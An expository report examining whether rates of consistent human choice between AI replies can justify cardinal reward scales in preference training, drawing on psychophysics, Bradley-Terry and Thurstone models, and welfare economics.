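# Whether human rating discriminability supports cardinal reward scales in preference training

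## How human judgments become reward numbers

Preference training methods adjust an AI model using human judgments of its outputs. People compare or grade the model's answers. A second model, the reward model, learns from those judgments to assign a number to any output. The first model is then trained further to produce outputs that get higher numbers. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

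When a rater prefers answer A to answer B, the judgment gives only their order. The reward model turns such judgments into numerical gaps, for example scoring A 1.1 above B and C 2.2 above D. In the standard methods, the size of the gap depends on discriminability, meaning how consistently a rater picks the same output when shown the same pair again. The more consistent the choice, the larger the gap. Psychologists and economists have long disputed whether consistency of choice can measure strength of preference, and much the same dispute applies to preference training.

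### The training procedure

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the method into three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow a user's questions. Second, they collect human preference data and train a reward model on it. Third, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

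RLHF is now only one part of a model's training after the initial training on text. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers teaches format and basic instruction-following, and a newer kind of reinforcement learning covers domains where a checker can verify the answer. Lambert describes RLHF as covering the rest, which is largely style and preferences that are hard to quantify. One of his examples is a user panicking about a presentation tomorrow. A blunt reply tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking it, while a warmer reply starts by acknowledging the stress. No checker can verify how much warmth is right, so the reward numbers for the two replies have to come from people.

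Lambert also warns that such a reward is at best a proxy for what developers want, and that training can optimize it too much. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and the weight on that penalty (lambda) also affects how much reward differences count.

### What raters supply

The simplest input is a rater's choice between two outputs, such as two replies to the panicking user. A single choice looks the same in the data whether the rater strongly preferred one reply or barely cared.

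In a graded comparison, raters also record how much better the preferred reply is, such as "slightly better" or "much better". Developers can discard the grade and keep only which reply was preferred, or they can use the grade in training as a margin, so that the reward model has to score a "much better" reply further above its rival than a "slightly better" one. Someone still has to choose the size of each margin, because the labels don't specify how many units of reward "much better" is worth.

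Raters can also score one output at a time, for instance out of seven. A developer can fit the reward model directly to these scores by minimising the squared difference between the predicted score and the rater's. This treats the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 6 to 7. Alternatively, the developer can convert the scores into comparisons between pairs of replies. Four replies with scores of 7, 5, 5 and 2 make six pairs. One pair is a tie, and the other five record only which reply scored higher, so 7 over 2 counts the same as 7 over 5.

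OpenAI currently has contractors score ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 7, several outlets reported in September 2026. The reports all rely on one investigation by the news site 404 Media, so they should count as one piece of evidence. In that investigation, *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) drew on leaked internal documents and described hundreds of contractors who rate and critique replies to real users' prompts. IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily* relays that reviewers summarise what the user wanted, then rate several versions of the reply on the seven-point scale. *Project Lily* (2026), in the Russian technology magazine Хакер, adds that the reviewer gets four replies, marks at least three good or bad passages, explains the choice and scores every reply. Anthropic separately confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review.

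According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, reviewers mark replies on whether they answer the question and whether they overdo AI-sounding phrases, emojis, flattery or a patronising tone. They flag obvious factual mistakes but otherwise do not grade accuracy. Хакер also reports that reviewers must lower the mark when a medical, legal or financial answer names no sources. A mark given under such a rule reflects both the reviewer's opinion and the guidelines. IBTimes Australia relays one contractor's complaint that the guidelines change often and have at times contradicted one another, so a 5 may not mean the same thing from one month to the next.

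### Order, size and the just-noticeable difference

An ordinal scale gives only the order of the items. Finishing places in a race, for example, show who came first, second and third, but not whether the winner was ahead by a second or an hour. Any numbers that keep the order work equally well, so 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 50 hold the same information.

A cardinal scale ranks items and also lets us compare the sizes of the differences between them. For example, a rise from 10 to 30 degrees Celsius is twice a rise from 10 to 20, and it remains twice as large in Fahrenheit because the conversion only moves the zero and changes the unit. A cardinal scale r can be replaced by a × r + c, with a greater than zero, but no other change preserves both the order and the relative sizes of the differences. Reward models also produce numbers, but whether the differences between them can be compared in this way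 depends on what the unit represents.

An old candidate for the unit, from psychology, is the just-noticeable difference (JND), the smallest difference that a person detects. In the nineteenth century the anatomist Ernst Heinrich Weber ran experiments with lifted weights and found that the just-noticeable increase was a roughly fixed proportion of the weight already in the hand. A person who just notices 2 extra grams on top of 100 needs about 4 on top of 200. The JND is statistical, since the same person catches a given difference on one trial and misses it on the next, so the experimenter runs many trials and chooses a detection rate as the threshold. Many psychologists use 50%, but 75% is a better convention for a choice between two options, because guessing alone gives 50% and 75% is midway between guessing and certainty.

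The psychometric curve plots the rate of correct choices against the true difference between two weights. It starts at 50% where the weights are equal and rises, flattening out towards 100% where the difference is unmistakable. The curve is steeper for a careful observer than for a distracted one. Its steepness depends on motivation and circumstances as well as on eyesight or touch, and this matters a good deal when the observers are contractors paid by the hour.

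An experimenter can measure the difference between two of Weber's weights on a balance before asking anybody to lift them, but has no such measurement for the warm reply and the blunt reply, so the horizontal axis of the curve is missing. The standard methods therefore assume a shape for the curve, called the link function, and use it to infer the differences from the observed choice rates.

### The Bradley-Terry model

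Lambert opens his chapter on reward models with the Bradley-Terry model, which is the usual choice of link function. It uses log-odds. If a rater picks A with probability p, the odds on A are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the log-odds equal the difference between the rewards:

ln [ P(A over B) / P(B over A) ] = r(A) − r(B)

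Solving for the probability gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is an S-shaped curve that passes through 50% when the rewards are equal. (The Thurstone model, its older rival, gets a very similar curve from the normal distribution.)

To fit a reward model, developers take many comparisons, each with a winner and a loser, and adjust the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible. For one comparison the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

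loss = −ln P(winner over loser) = ln (1 + exp(−(r(winner) − r(loser))))

When the two rewards are equal, the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. It falls to 0.29 when the winner's reward is 1.10 higher and to 0.11 when it is 2.20 higher. Training on a recorded choice therefore pushes the winner's reward up and the loser's down. The size of the gradient on each reward is one minus the probability that the model already gives to that choice, so a surprising choice moves the rewards much more than an expected one.

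Suppose raters compare the warm reply with the blunt one 100 times and pick the warm one 75 times. If the model predicts that raters pick the warm reply with probability p, the 75 choices push the reward gap wider with a total force of 75 × (1 − p), and the other 25 push it narrower with a force of 25 × p. The two forces balance when p is 0.75, which puts the gap at 1.10. The gap stops growing there because raters sometimes pick the blunt reply. If they had picked the warm reply all 100 times, the loss would keep pushing the gap wider, and only the limits of the reward model or the training run would stop it.

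Raters see most pairs only once or a few times. The reward model, a neural network, generalizes from similar pairs, so the preference rate behind a given reward gap is usually an estimate across many prompts and many people. A rate of nine in ten could therefore come from one person who wavers a little or from ten people with firm preferences, one of whom disagrees with the rest.

The loss contains only differences, and adding a constant to every reward therefore changes nothing. If the warm reply has 1.10 and the blunt one 0, the predicted choice rate is 75%. Add 100 to both and the difference is still 1.10:

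(r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c) = r(A) − r(B)

The constant added to the rewards may even differ from prompt to prompt, since raters compare replies to the same prompt. This evidence therefore doesn't show that a reply with a reward of 5 on one prompt is better than a reply with a reward of 3 on another. Doubling all the rewards, however, would change the 75% prediction to 90%, which no longer fits the data. So the zero point of the reward scale is arbitrary, but its unit depends on the amount of noise in the choices.

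The whole dispute turns on that last point, and it helps to write the noise out. Let v(A) be the value that a rater really places on output A. Let b be the rater's sensitivity, the factor that converts a difference in value into log-odds of choice:

log-odds of choosing A = b × (v(A) − v(B))

A higher sensitivity, b, means less noise in the rater's choices. The fitted reward difference is b multiplied by the difference in value, and the two can't be separated using choices alone. A log-odds of 2.20 might come from a large difference in value and a careless rater, or from a small difference and a careful one.

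Real raters vary widely in b. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a contractor who has worked on models for various AI companies admits to ignoring the results and choosing at random, or picking the worst output on purpose. Choosing at random corresponds to a b of zero, and deliberate sabotage to a negative b. One contractor's account is only an anecdote, and some of these projects have more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document that Cox obtained. But even a small share of such raters changes the measurement. Suppose, hypothetically, that one in ten contractors clicks at random on a pair where attentive raters pick the better reply 90% of the time. The overall rate drops to 86%, and the fitted gap drops from 2.20 to 1.82, even though nobody's opinion of the replies has changed.

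### From choice rates to JNDs

With the threshold at a 75% choice rate, one just-noticeable difference (JND) corresponds to odds of 3 to 1 and log-odds of ln 3, about 1.10. Each further JND multiplies the odds by three, so two JNDs correspond to odds of 9 to 1, a 90% choice rate, and log-odds of ln 9, about 2.20.

| Choice rate | Odds | Log-odds | JNDs | Choice rate if the rater's noise doubles |
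|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 63% | 1.7 to 1 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 57% |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 1.10 | 1 | 63% |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 | 2 | 75% |
| 96% | 27 to 1 | 3.30 | 3 | 84% |
| 99% | 81 to 1 | 4.39 | 4 | 90% |

The last column shows the same pair, with the same difference in value, when b falls by half because the rater is tired or the text is long. A pair at 90% drops to 75%, and the better reply's lead on the fitted scale shrinks from two JNDs to one.

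The table also shows that choices provide little evidence about the size of large differences. Increasing a difference from two JNDs to four changes about nine choices in a hundred, and a few accidental clicks can hide that change.

### Where the size of a difference matters

Training requires more than a ranking of replies, although a ranking would be enough if a developer only had to pick the best of several replies to one prompt.

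The same model answers every prompt, and a change that improves some answers can make others worse, so training in effect weighs gains on some prompts against losses on others. Consider a hypothetical rater who cares equally about the tone of an email and the correctness of a drug dosage. Tone is easy to see, and the rater picks the better email 90% of the time. The dosage error is hard to spot without looking it up, and the rater catches it 75% of the time. The fitted rewards then make the better email tone worth twice as much as the correct dosage. These conditions are realistic, since Хакер reports that reviewers on Project Lily are not required to check answers against outside sources.

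The same difficulty arises when combining judgments from different raters. Suppose Ana picks the warm reply 90% of the time and Ben picks the blunt one 75% of the time. Ana's preference is twice as large as Ben's in JNDs, so the warm reply wins on that measure. But if Ben's sensitivity is a third of Ana's, his difference in value is 1.5 times hers, and the blunt reply should win. (This assumes that Ana's values can be compared with Ben's at all, which many economists would deny.) Ordinary reward modelling pools their choices, which puts the warm reply ahead at 57.5% and gives a fitted gap of 0.30.

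The sizes of rewards, not just their order, also matter when outcomes are uncertain. A language model samples its answers, so training compares distributions of possible outputs by their average reward. Suppose a poor reply has a reward of 0, a decent one 1 and an excellent one 3. A model that gives excellent and poor replies half the time each averages 1.5, which is better than the average of 1 for a model that always gives decent replies. If the excellent reply's reward were 1.5 instead, the order of the three replies would be the same, but the first model would average 0.75 and score below the second.

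There are roughly three views on whether rating discriminability supports a cardinal reward scale. Some hold that the just-noticeable difference (JND) is a valid unit, so two JNDs are twice as much as one. Critics hold that choice rates measure how well a rater detects a difference, not how much the difference is worth. Others hold that training needs only the order of the outputs, so it can work whether or not the unit is valid.

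## The case that detectable differences give one rater's scale

The JND is most likely to be a valid unit when one rater compares the same outputs many times under steady conditions. There is then no disagreement between people, and the rater's sensitivity, b, stays constant. The rater's choices still vary, and the argument is that they vary regularly enough to show how large the differences between outputs are, as well as which output the rater prefers.

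### Fechner's sum of small steps

In *Elemente der Psychophysik* (1860), Gustav Fechner built a scale of sensation from Weber's finding about lifted weights. In the usual account, he treated every just-noticeable difference (JND) as the same amount of sensation and counted how many fit between two stimuli.

If the just-noticeable increase is 2%, the first step up from 100 grams leads to 102, the next to about 104, and 35 steps lead to 200. Another 35 lead from 200 to 400. The two intervals are therefore equal in sensation, though one covers twice as many grams as the other. In general

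number of JNDs from a to b = ln(b / a) / ln(1 + w)

where w is the just-noticeable proportion, here 0.02. Sensation grows with the logarithm of the weight, which is Fechner's law.

Weber's experiments support only counting detectable steps. In reconstructing Fechner's reasoning, *The Fechnerian Idea* (Dzhafarov and Colonius, 2011) points out that it is a further assumption that each step feels equally large, and that Weber's law could hold even if this assumption were false.

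Even with that assumption, counting steps does not determine the scale exactly. In *Psychophysical foundations of the Cobb–Douglas utility function*, Argenziano and Gilboa (2017) consider a consumer who prefers one option to another only when its utility is higher by more than a fixed threshold. Any scale that describes this consumer must preserve the number of threshold-sized steps between two options, but the spacing of utilities within a step is arbitrary. Argenziano and Gilboa argue that the number of steps measures intensity of preference and gives empirical meaning to claims such as the diminishing marginal utility of money. The scale is therefore cardinal to about the nearest step, which is precise enough to compare a gap of thirty steps with a gap of ten, but not much use for replies that all lie within a step or two of one another.

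For AI replies there is a more basic problem, which is that they have no weight in grams to increase by 2%.

### Thurstone's law and the equal-noise case

The psychologist Louis Thurstone found a way to do without the physical measurement. *Psychophysical Analysis* describes the traditional approach as one that assumes just noticeable differences (JNDs) are equal by definition. Thurstone's own approach, set out in full in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), derives the distances between items from how inconsistently a rater compares them. It works for handwriting specimens and children's drawings as well as for weights, and nothing in it rules out chatbot replies.

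Each time a rater looks at a reply, Thurstone supposed, it produces an impression somewhere on a mental scale of excellence. The impression varies from one occasion to the next, and he called the size of this variation the discriminal dispersion. The rater picks whichever reply makes the higher impression at that moment. When two replies are close, their impressions overlap, and the rater sometimes picks the one that is worse on average. The law is

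S(A) − S(B) = x × √(σA² + σB² − 2 r σA σB)

Here S is a reply's position on the scale, and σ is the dispersion of the rater's impressions of it. The choice rate, converted into standard deviations on the normal curve, is x, so a 75% rate gives 0.67. The correlation between the rater's impressions of the two replies is r. It is positive when, for example, a generous mood leads the rater to see more merit in both replies. It is negative when a very good reply makes the other look worse.

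This equation has too many unknowns if every pair can have its own r. Thurstone worked through five cases. Case I takes a single r for the whole series, and the smallest solvable set then has five specimens, which give ten choice rates for nine unknowns. Case II applies the same equation to a group of judges, and Cases III to V simplify it step by step. In Case V the impressions are independent and all the dispersions are equal, which leaves

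S(A) − S(B) = 1.41 × σ × x

The distance is now proportional to x, and one just-noticeable difference (JND) is the same distance everywhere on the scale. The zero point is arbitrary and the common dispersion is the unit, so the scale is cardinal.

The distances Case V gives depend on its assumption that all items have equal dispersions. A rater might react to a plain factual reply in much the same way on every reading, but to a rambling one differently each time. If both replies have a dispersion of 1, a 75% choice rate puts them 0.95 apart. If the rambling reply has a dispersion of 3, the same rate puts them 2.13 apart. Thurstone thought Case V suitable for "rather coarse scaling" and expected a version with slightly unequal dispersions to prove the most useful. The Bradley-Terry model also assumes equal dispersions. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues,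 2026), a survey of the statistics, describes a version in which every item's utility gets random noise from the same distribution.

Thurstone defined the scale as the spacing that makes the impressions of each specimen normally distributed, so he did not regard the normal curve as an assumption, at least for a single observer. He added that an experimenter can test this definition, because the spacing that makes the impressions of one specimen normal should also make those of its neighbours normal. He admitted that nobody had yet shown that the normal curve passes this test best, but he kept it because its scale values agreed closely with the data he had.

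### Debreu's conditions

The economist Gerard Debreu showed in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958) that noisy choices can determine a cardinal scale without any assumption about the curve. Most economists of the time held that choices reveal only an order. The philosopher Patrick Suppes also studied noisy choice as a basis for cardinal utility, and Baccelli and Mongin (2016) describe him as working against an "ordinalist tide".

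Write P(A,B) for the rate at which the rater picks A over B. Debreu needed three conditions:

- The rater always picks one of the two, so P(A,B) and P(B,A) add up to 1.
- P(A,B) is at most P(C,D) exactly when P(A,C) is at most P(B,D). This is the quadruple condition.
- There are no gaps in the supply of options. If the rater picks A over B less than 80% of the time and A over D more than 80% of the time, some option C exists that loses to A exactly 80% of the time.

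If all three hold, there is a utility u such that P(A,B) ≤ P(C,D) exactly when u(A) − u(B) ≤ u(C) − u(D). Only the zero and the unit of u can be chosen arbitrarily, so the scale is cardinal.

The quadruple condition comes from arithmetic. Suppose houses A, B, C and D stand in that order on a straight road. If the distance from A to B equals the distance from C to D, then the distance from A to C must equal the distance from B to D. Debreu required choice rates to behave like distances in this respect. His theorem uses only the order of the rates, so if one pair gets 80% and another 70%, it matters which rate is higher but not by how much.

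The theorem is limited by its other two conditions and by the range where it applies. A finite set of replies always has gaps, so a developer can only treat the third condition as an idealization. The quadruple condition fails when choices become certain. Suppose the rater always picks A over B and C over D, although the C–D gap is larger. Both rates are 100%, so the condition requires P(A,C) and P(B,D) to be equal, but the unequal gaps will make them differ.

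Such a scale can also be derived without noisy choices. Debreu's *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* applies one geometrical result to noisy choices, to choices between uncertain prospects and to options made up of independent factors. Suppes and Winet's earlier *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences* (1955) takes a more direct approach. In its example, a housewife gets a toaster and a floor waxer and must decide whether to trade the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. Her decision shows which trade brings the larger gain. Debreu's method for noisy choices compares choice rates instead, so it assumes that a higher rate means a larger difference in value, an assumption that critics of the JND dispute.

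### Testing whether the steps add up

Critics once objected that psychologists' scales of sensation did not count as measurement, because sensations can't be added in a way anyone can check, as lengths can by laying rods end to end. *Norman Campbell's Theory of Fundamental Measurement* presents Guild as the most extreme of these critics. He held that calling the JND method measurement adds nothing to its significance. The best answer to this objection is a test that the JND scale could fail.

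Suppose a rater compares three replies many times, and picks A over B 75% of the time and B over C 75% of the time. A is then one JND above B, and B is one JND above C. If JNDs add up, A is two JNDs above C, and each model gives a definite prediction for a pair that the rater has not yet seen:

- Bradley-Terry adds the log-odds, 1.10 + 1.10 = 2.20, which gives a choice rate of 90%.
- Thurstone's Case V adds the standard deviations, 0.67 + 0.67 = 1.35 after rounding, which gives 91%.

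An ordinary ranking predicts much less. It puts A above C, so the rate should be over 50%, and that's all.

The rater now compares A with C. An additive scale requires A to win about 90% of the time. If A wins 80% of the time, neither model fits, though one with a different link function might. If A wins only 60% of the time, no link function can fit, because A would have a smaller lead over C than over B, even though C is below B. This would break a rule that Fang and colleagues call strong stochastic transitivity, which says that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. They note that every model built on differences in utility implies this rule. If A wins less than 50% of the time, the preferences are circular, because C usually beats A.

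A hundred comparisons of A with C are enough to tell 90% from 75%, but telling 90% from 91% would take about 2,800, even if the two 75% rates were known exactly. So three replies can show whether the steps roughly add up, but they provide almost no evidence about which of the two curves is correct.

More replies make the test stricter. Ten replies make 45 pairs and so 45 choice rates, but a Bradley-Terry or Case V scale has only nine gaps to adjust to fit them, so the other 36 rates can be used to test the scale. With at least four replies, Debreu's condition can also be tested without assuming a particular link function. If the rater picks A over B 75% of the time and C over D 75% of the time, then the rates for A over C and B over D must match. If they are 90% and 70%, the scale fails under any link function.

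The strongest point in favour of the JND as one rater's unit is that it can be tested, because numbers fitted to some of the rater's choices have to predict the rest. If those predictions held on many pairs, the rater's scale would contain more information than an order, whatever one calls the thing being measured. The report later covers whether real preference data pass this test.

### Large gaps depend on the curve

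Even if a rater passes the test, a single choice rate leaves the size of a large gap uncertain, because the estimate depends on the choice model. A 99% rate means odds of 99 to 1, which under Bradley-Terry is ln 99 / ln 3, or 4.2 JNDs. On the normal curve, 99% is 2.33 standard deviations from the middle and one JND is 0.67, so the same pair is only 3.4 JNDs apart.

The table adds a third curve, which results if impressions of each reply are spread evenly over a fixed range instead of bunching in the middle. Thurstone considered this flat distribution and expected the data to rule it out.

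| Choice rate | JNDs, Bradley-Terry | JNDs, Thurstone Case V | JNDs, flat distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| 75% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 95% | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| 99% | 4.2 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| 99.9% | 6.3 | 4.6 | 3.3 |

For choice rates up to about 90%, which curve we use hardly affects the number of JNDs. At 99.9%, Bradley-Terry gives nearly twice as many JNDs as the flat distribution. But rates near 100%, where the curves differ most, are weak evidence of the size of a difference in any case.

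Thurstone allowed for this by weighting each observed rate by its reliability. His formula gives a 55% rate about nine times the weight of a 99% rate from the same number of judgments. He also remarked that psychological scales are based on comparisons close to the threshold.

Fechner's idea of adding up small steps suggests a way around the problem. To measure the gap between replies A and E, a researcher finds three replies in between, so that the rater picks each reply in the sequence over the next 75% of the time. The gap is then four JNDs under all three curves, because they agree at 75%. With enough of these sequences, a statistician can estimate the curve instead of assuming it. Fang and colleagues mention recent work by Song and others on a model that leaves the link function unspecified. But somebody has to find or write the intermediate replies, and the rater has to judge each pair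 many times. Without intermediate replies, an estimate that one reply is 4.2 JNDs better than another depends partly on assuming the logistic curve.

### Luce and Edwards on Fechner's sum

The psychologists R. Duncan Luce and Ward Edwards raised the best-known mathematical objection in 1958. A JND is a step of definite size, but in the usual account Fechner treated it as infinitely small so he could add the steps with calculus. This hardly matters when the just-noticeable increase is 2%, since calculus gives 34.7 steps from 100 grams to 200 instead of 35. When the increase is 20%, it gives 3.5 steps instead of 3.8.

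As long as Weber's law holds, the error is the same for every step, so it changes only the unit. If the threshold follows another rule, the method can make JNDs unequal, which contradicts its own assumption that they are all equal. Suppose the threshold is the square root of the intensity, so that it is 1 at an intensity of 1 and 10 at an intensity of 100. Integration then makes the JND at 1 worth 0.83 units and the JND at 100 worth 0.98.

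Luce and Edwards wanted to start instead from the choice rates and look for a scale on which each rate depends only on the difference between two positions. Counting whole steps is also safe, because it doesn't require treating the steps as infinitely small.

Dzhafarov and Colonius defend Fechner by arguing that he never used JNDs to derive his law. He began with the principle that the felt difference between two stimuli depends only on their ratio, and he required felt differences to add up, so that the difference from a to c equals the difference from a to b plus that from b to c. The logarithm is the only well-behaved function that satisfies both requirements. He used JNDs only later, as an approximate way of counting that becomes more accurate as the steps get smaller.

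They also propose measuring how steeply the psychometric curve rises at each stimulus, treating that slope as the observer's local sensitivity, and adding up the sensitivities along the path from one stimulus to another. This more general method uses no finite steps and doesn't need Weber's law.

The defence upholds Fechner's mathematics but doesn't provide everything a reward model needs. Dzhafarov and Colonius acknowledge that their sum can exist even when the kind of scale Luce and Edwards wanted does not. Such a distance might not predict how often the rater picks one reply over another, which a Bradley-Terry reward must do. Dzhafarov and Colonius have extended the method to items with no physical scale by using judgments of whether two items are the same or different, but two replies can be very different and equally good. Preference training needs the kind of scale Luce and Edwards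 wanted, and Thurstone's and Debreu's scales qualify when their conditions hold.

### Stevens's direct estimates

The psychologist S. S. Stevens objected on experimental grounds. He asked people directly how strong a sensation was, a method called magnitude estimation. An observer gives a number for how bright one light seems, then gives other lights numbers in proportion. The numbers follow a power of the physical intensity instead of its logarithm. For brightness the power is about one third, so a light must be eight times as intense to seem twice as bright.

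Three lights have intensities of 1, 8 and 64. If Weber's law holds, the same number of JNDs separates the first from the second as the second from the third. But an observer who calls the first light 10 will call the others about 20 and 40, which makes the upper gap twice the lower one. Counting JNDs and asking for numbers therefore give the same order but different relative gap sizes.

Eisler and Montgomery explain that pairs an observer confuses equally often are equally far apart on a scale if the just noticeable difference (JND) has a constant size on that scale and certain other assumptions hold. On most of the magnitude scales they discuss, the JND instead rose with the magnitude.

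Defenders of the JND can reply that magnitude estimates don't provide a fixed standard either. The power changes with the range of stimuli, the person, and the procedure, for example when observers adjust a light to match a number instead of giving a number to a light. The two results may also be compatible. In the example, equal numbers of JNDs correspond to equal ratios, from 10 to 20 and from 20 to 40, as one would expect if observers feel equal steps and report each one by multiplying by the same factor. Argenziano and Gilboa think Stevens's law is probably the better description of subjective perception and Weber's law the better first approximation to what people can tell apart.

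I think that is about where the evidence leaves it.

 The magnitude estimates don't refute the JND scale, but they do show that it has a rival with the same order and different sizes.

### The 75% criterion and differences below it

The 75% threshold is a convention, and Dzhafarov and Colonius point out that the just-noticeable difference (JND) becomes arbitrarily small as the chosen threshold approaches 50%. Because the unit depends on this choice, the scale may seem conventional too.

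The reply is that a smaller unit doesn't change the ratios between gaps if the steps add up. Under Bradley-Terry, the just-noticeable difference (JND) at a 60% criterion is 0.37 times the JND at a 75% criterion. Every gap then contains about 2.7 times as many JNDs, so a gap twice as large as another stays twice as large. If the steps did not add up, counting 60% steps and counting 75% steps could give different ratios for the same gaps.

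Differences too small to notice are harder to interpret. Luce gave the example of two cups of coffee, one with a single extra grain of sugar. Nobody prefers one to the other, and the same is true of any two cups that differ by one grain, yet a cup with several thousand extra grains tastes quite different. At least some of the grains must therefore make a difference, even though nobody notices it.

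Ben (2025), in *Quality Precision*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar case, in which a manufacturer replaces ice-cream ingredients one by one with cheaper ones. Quality slips from 100 to 98 to 96, and no customer notices any single change. When it reaches 90, a rival introduces ice cream of quality 100, and nearly everyone can tell that it is better. The smallest steps still puzzle Ben. One string can be longer than another even if no ruler can measure the difference, but enjoyment happens in the mind, and he finds it odd to say that someone enjoys one thing more without being able to tell the difference. He sides with the view that unnoticed differences are real, but says the idea is confused at the moment.

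Choice rates make the puzzle less sharp, because noticing a difference is a matter of degree. A taster who picks the better ice cream 51% of the time can't reliably tell the two apart in one tasting, but about 10,000 tastings would distinguish that rate from guessing. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a 51% preference is 0.04 of a JND, and about 27 such steps add up to one JND.

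## The case that detectable differences give a common unit across people

Ana's and Ben's scales each use that person's own just-noticeable difference (JND) as the unit. Neither scale alone justifies weighing Ana's two-JND preference for the warm reply against Ben's one-JND preference for the blunt reply. A few economists still think the comparison is justified, because one JND should count the same whoever notices it. They were thinking about taxes and wine, but most of their reasoning, including its weak points, also applies to raters.

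### Edgeworth's unit

The economist Francis Edgeworth wanted a mathematics of happiness, and in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881) he answered the objection that happiness has no unit. He proposed measuring both the intensity and the duration of pleasure in units of the smallest increase a person can perceive, an idea he took from the psychologists who followed Fechner. He called the equality of all just-perceivable increases "a first principle incapable of proof", much like the rule in probability theory that gives equal chances to cases nobody can tell apart.

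To compare pleasure across people, Edgeworth added a third dimension, the number of people who feel it. Anyone who feels one unit of intensity for one unit of time counts for one. He had already stated the practical rule in *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879). If one pleasure is five just-perceivable steps above zero and another is one step above, giving the first to one person is worth as much as giving the second to five people for the same length of time.

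Edgeworth expected that just-detectable increases in pleasure would be hard to count, and thought that people can mostly tell only which of two amounts of pleasure is larger. The bigger problem is that he assumed, without argument, that one person's just-detectable increase equals another's. Later economists tried to derive this from assumptions that are easier to accept.

### Preferences with a threshold

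The later versions start from preferences instead of pleasures. Standard economic theory assumes that indifference is transitive, so a person who is indifferent between x and y, and between y and z, must be indifferent between x and z. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, dropped that assumption. In a semiorder, each option x has a utility u(x), and there is a fixed threshold δ greater than zero, such that

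a person prefers x to y exactly when u(x) − u(y) > δ

A person is indifferent between two options when their utilities differ by no more than a threshold, δ. If δ is 1 and three replies have utilities of 0, 0.6 and 1.2, the rater is indifferent between the first and second and between the second and third, but prefers the third to the first. Similarly, in Luce's example, each cup of coffee has one more grain of sugar than the last, and a person is indifferent between neighboring cups but not between cups that are far enough apart.

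Not every pattern of preference fits a threshold. Argenziano and Gilboa (2016), in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, give Luce's two conditions:

- If a person prefers x to y and y to z, and is indifferent between z and w, then the person prefers x to w.
- If a person prefers x to y and z to w, and is indifferent between y and z, then the person prefers x to w.

Both conditions require two noticeable steps to outweigh one unnoticeable gap. Luce proved that, for a finite set of options, a utility function and a single threshold can represent any preferences that meet both conditions.

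The threshold also makes the utilities nearly unique, because it fixes the number of steps between options. If the supply of options is rich enough, we can replace u by f(u) only when f is increasing and

f(a + δ) = f(a) + δ

A semiorder is a coarse reading of the same choice rates that a reward model uses. At the usual 75% rate, one JND is 1.10 in log-odds under the Bradley-Terry model, so a rater with sensitivity b has the threshold

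δ = 1.10 / b

and a rater with twice the sensitivity has half the threshold. Luce himself published a separate model of choice rates in 1959, which for pairs of options has the Bradley-Terry form, and Horan, in *Threshold Luce Rules*, has since built a single model that covers both.

### Ng's argument from unnoticed losses

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng derived Edgeworth's unit in a 1975 article, *Bentham or Bergson?* He started from what he called finite sensibility, the fact that nobody can discriminate infinitely finely. He then added one moral assumption, the Weak Majority Preference Criterion. For an even number of people, it makes x socially better than y if at least half of them prefer x and nobody prefers y. (With an odd number, one person short of a majority is enough, provided that at least one other person is no worse off.)

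Because preferences have thresholds, some people may lose a little from the change without noticing, even if nobody prefers y. The criterion therefore lets noticeable gains for half the people outweigh unnoticeable losses for the other half, and likewise lets noticeable losses outweigh unnoticeable gains. Between these two cases, half the people gain exactly one threshold and half lose exactly one. If social welfare changes smoothly with people's utilities, this change must leave social welfare the same.

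Ng's argument makes two such changes in a row. With four people, and utilities in JNDs, they look like this:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First change | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Second change | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Total | +2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Neither change affects social welfare, so making both doesn't affect it either. Together, they take two just-noticeable differences (JNDs) from person 4 and give two to person 1. The same argument works for any two people, so a JND must count the same for everyone, and social welfare depends only on the sum of JNDs across people.

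The derivation is neat, but I don't think the criterion is as weak as its name suggests.

The criterion ranks a gain that one person barely notices above a loss that another just fails to notice, though it looks like a rule about majorities. Suppose Dora is drowsy and notices only large changes, while Ana is alert and notices small ones. If only these two are affected, the criterion approves of taking almost her full detection threshold from Dora to give Ana slightly more than hers. Anyone who suspects that Dora's loss is bigger than Ana's gain will reject the criterion itself.

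### Argenziano and Gilboa's theorem

Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, reach the same sum without counting majorities. Each person i has a private bundle of goods and a semiorder over such bundles, with utility ui and threshold δi. A planner has a semiorder over complete allocations, with utility u0 and threshold δ0. The utilities are continuous, and every bundle has some noticeably better and some noticeably worse alternative. One axiom, Consistency, connects the planner to the people:

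If only person i's bundle changes, the planner prefers the new allocation exactly when person i prefers the new bundle.

The theorem then gives the planner's utility as

u0 = c + (δ0/δ1) × u1 + (δ0/δ2) × u2 + … + (δ0/δn) × un

where c is a constant. The proof has three main steps.

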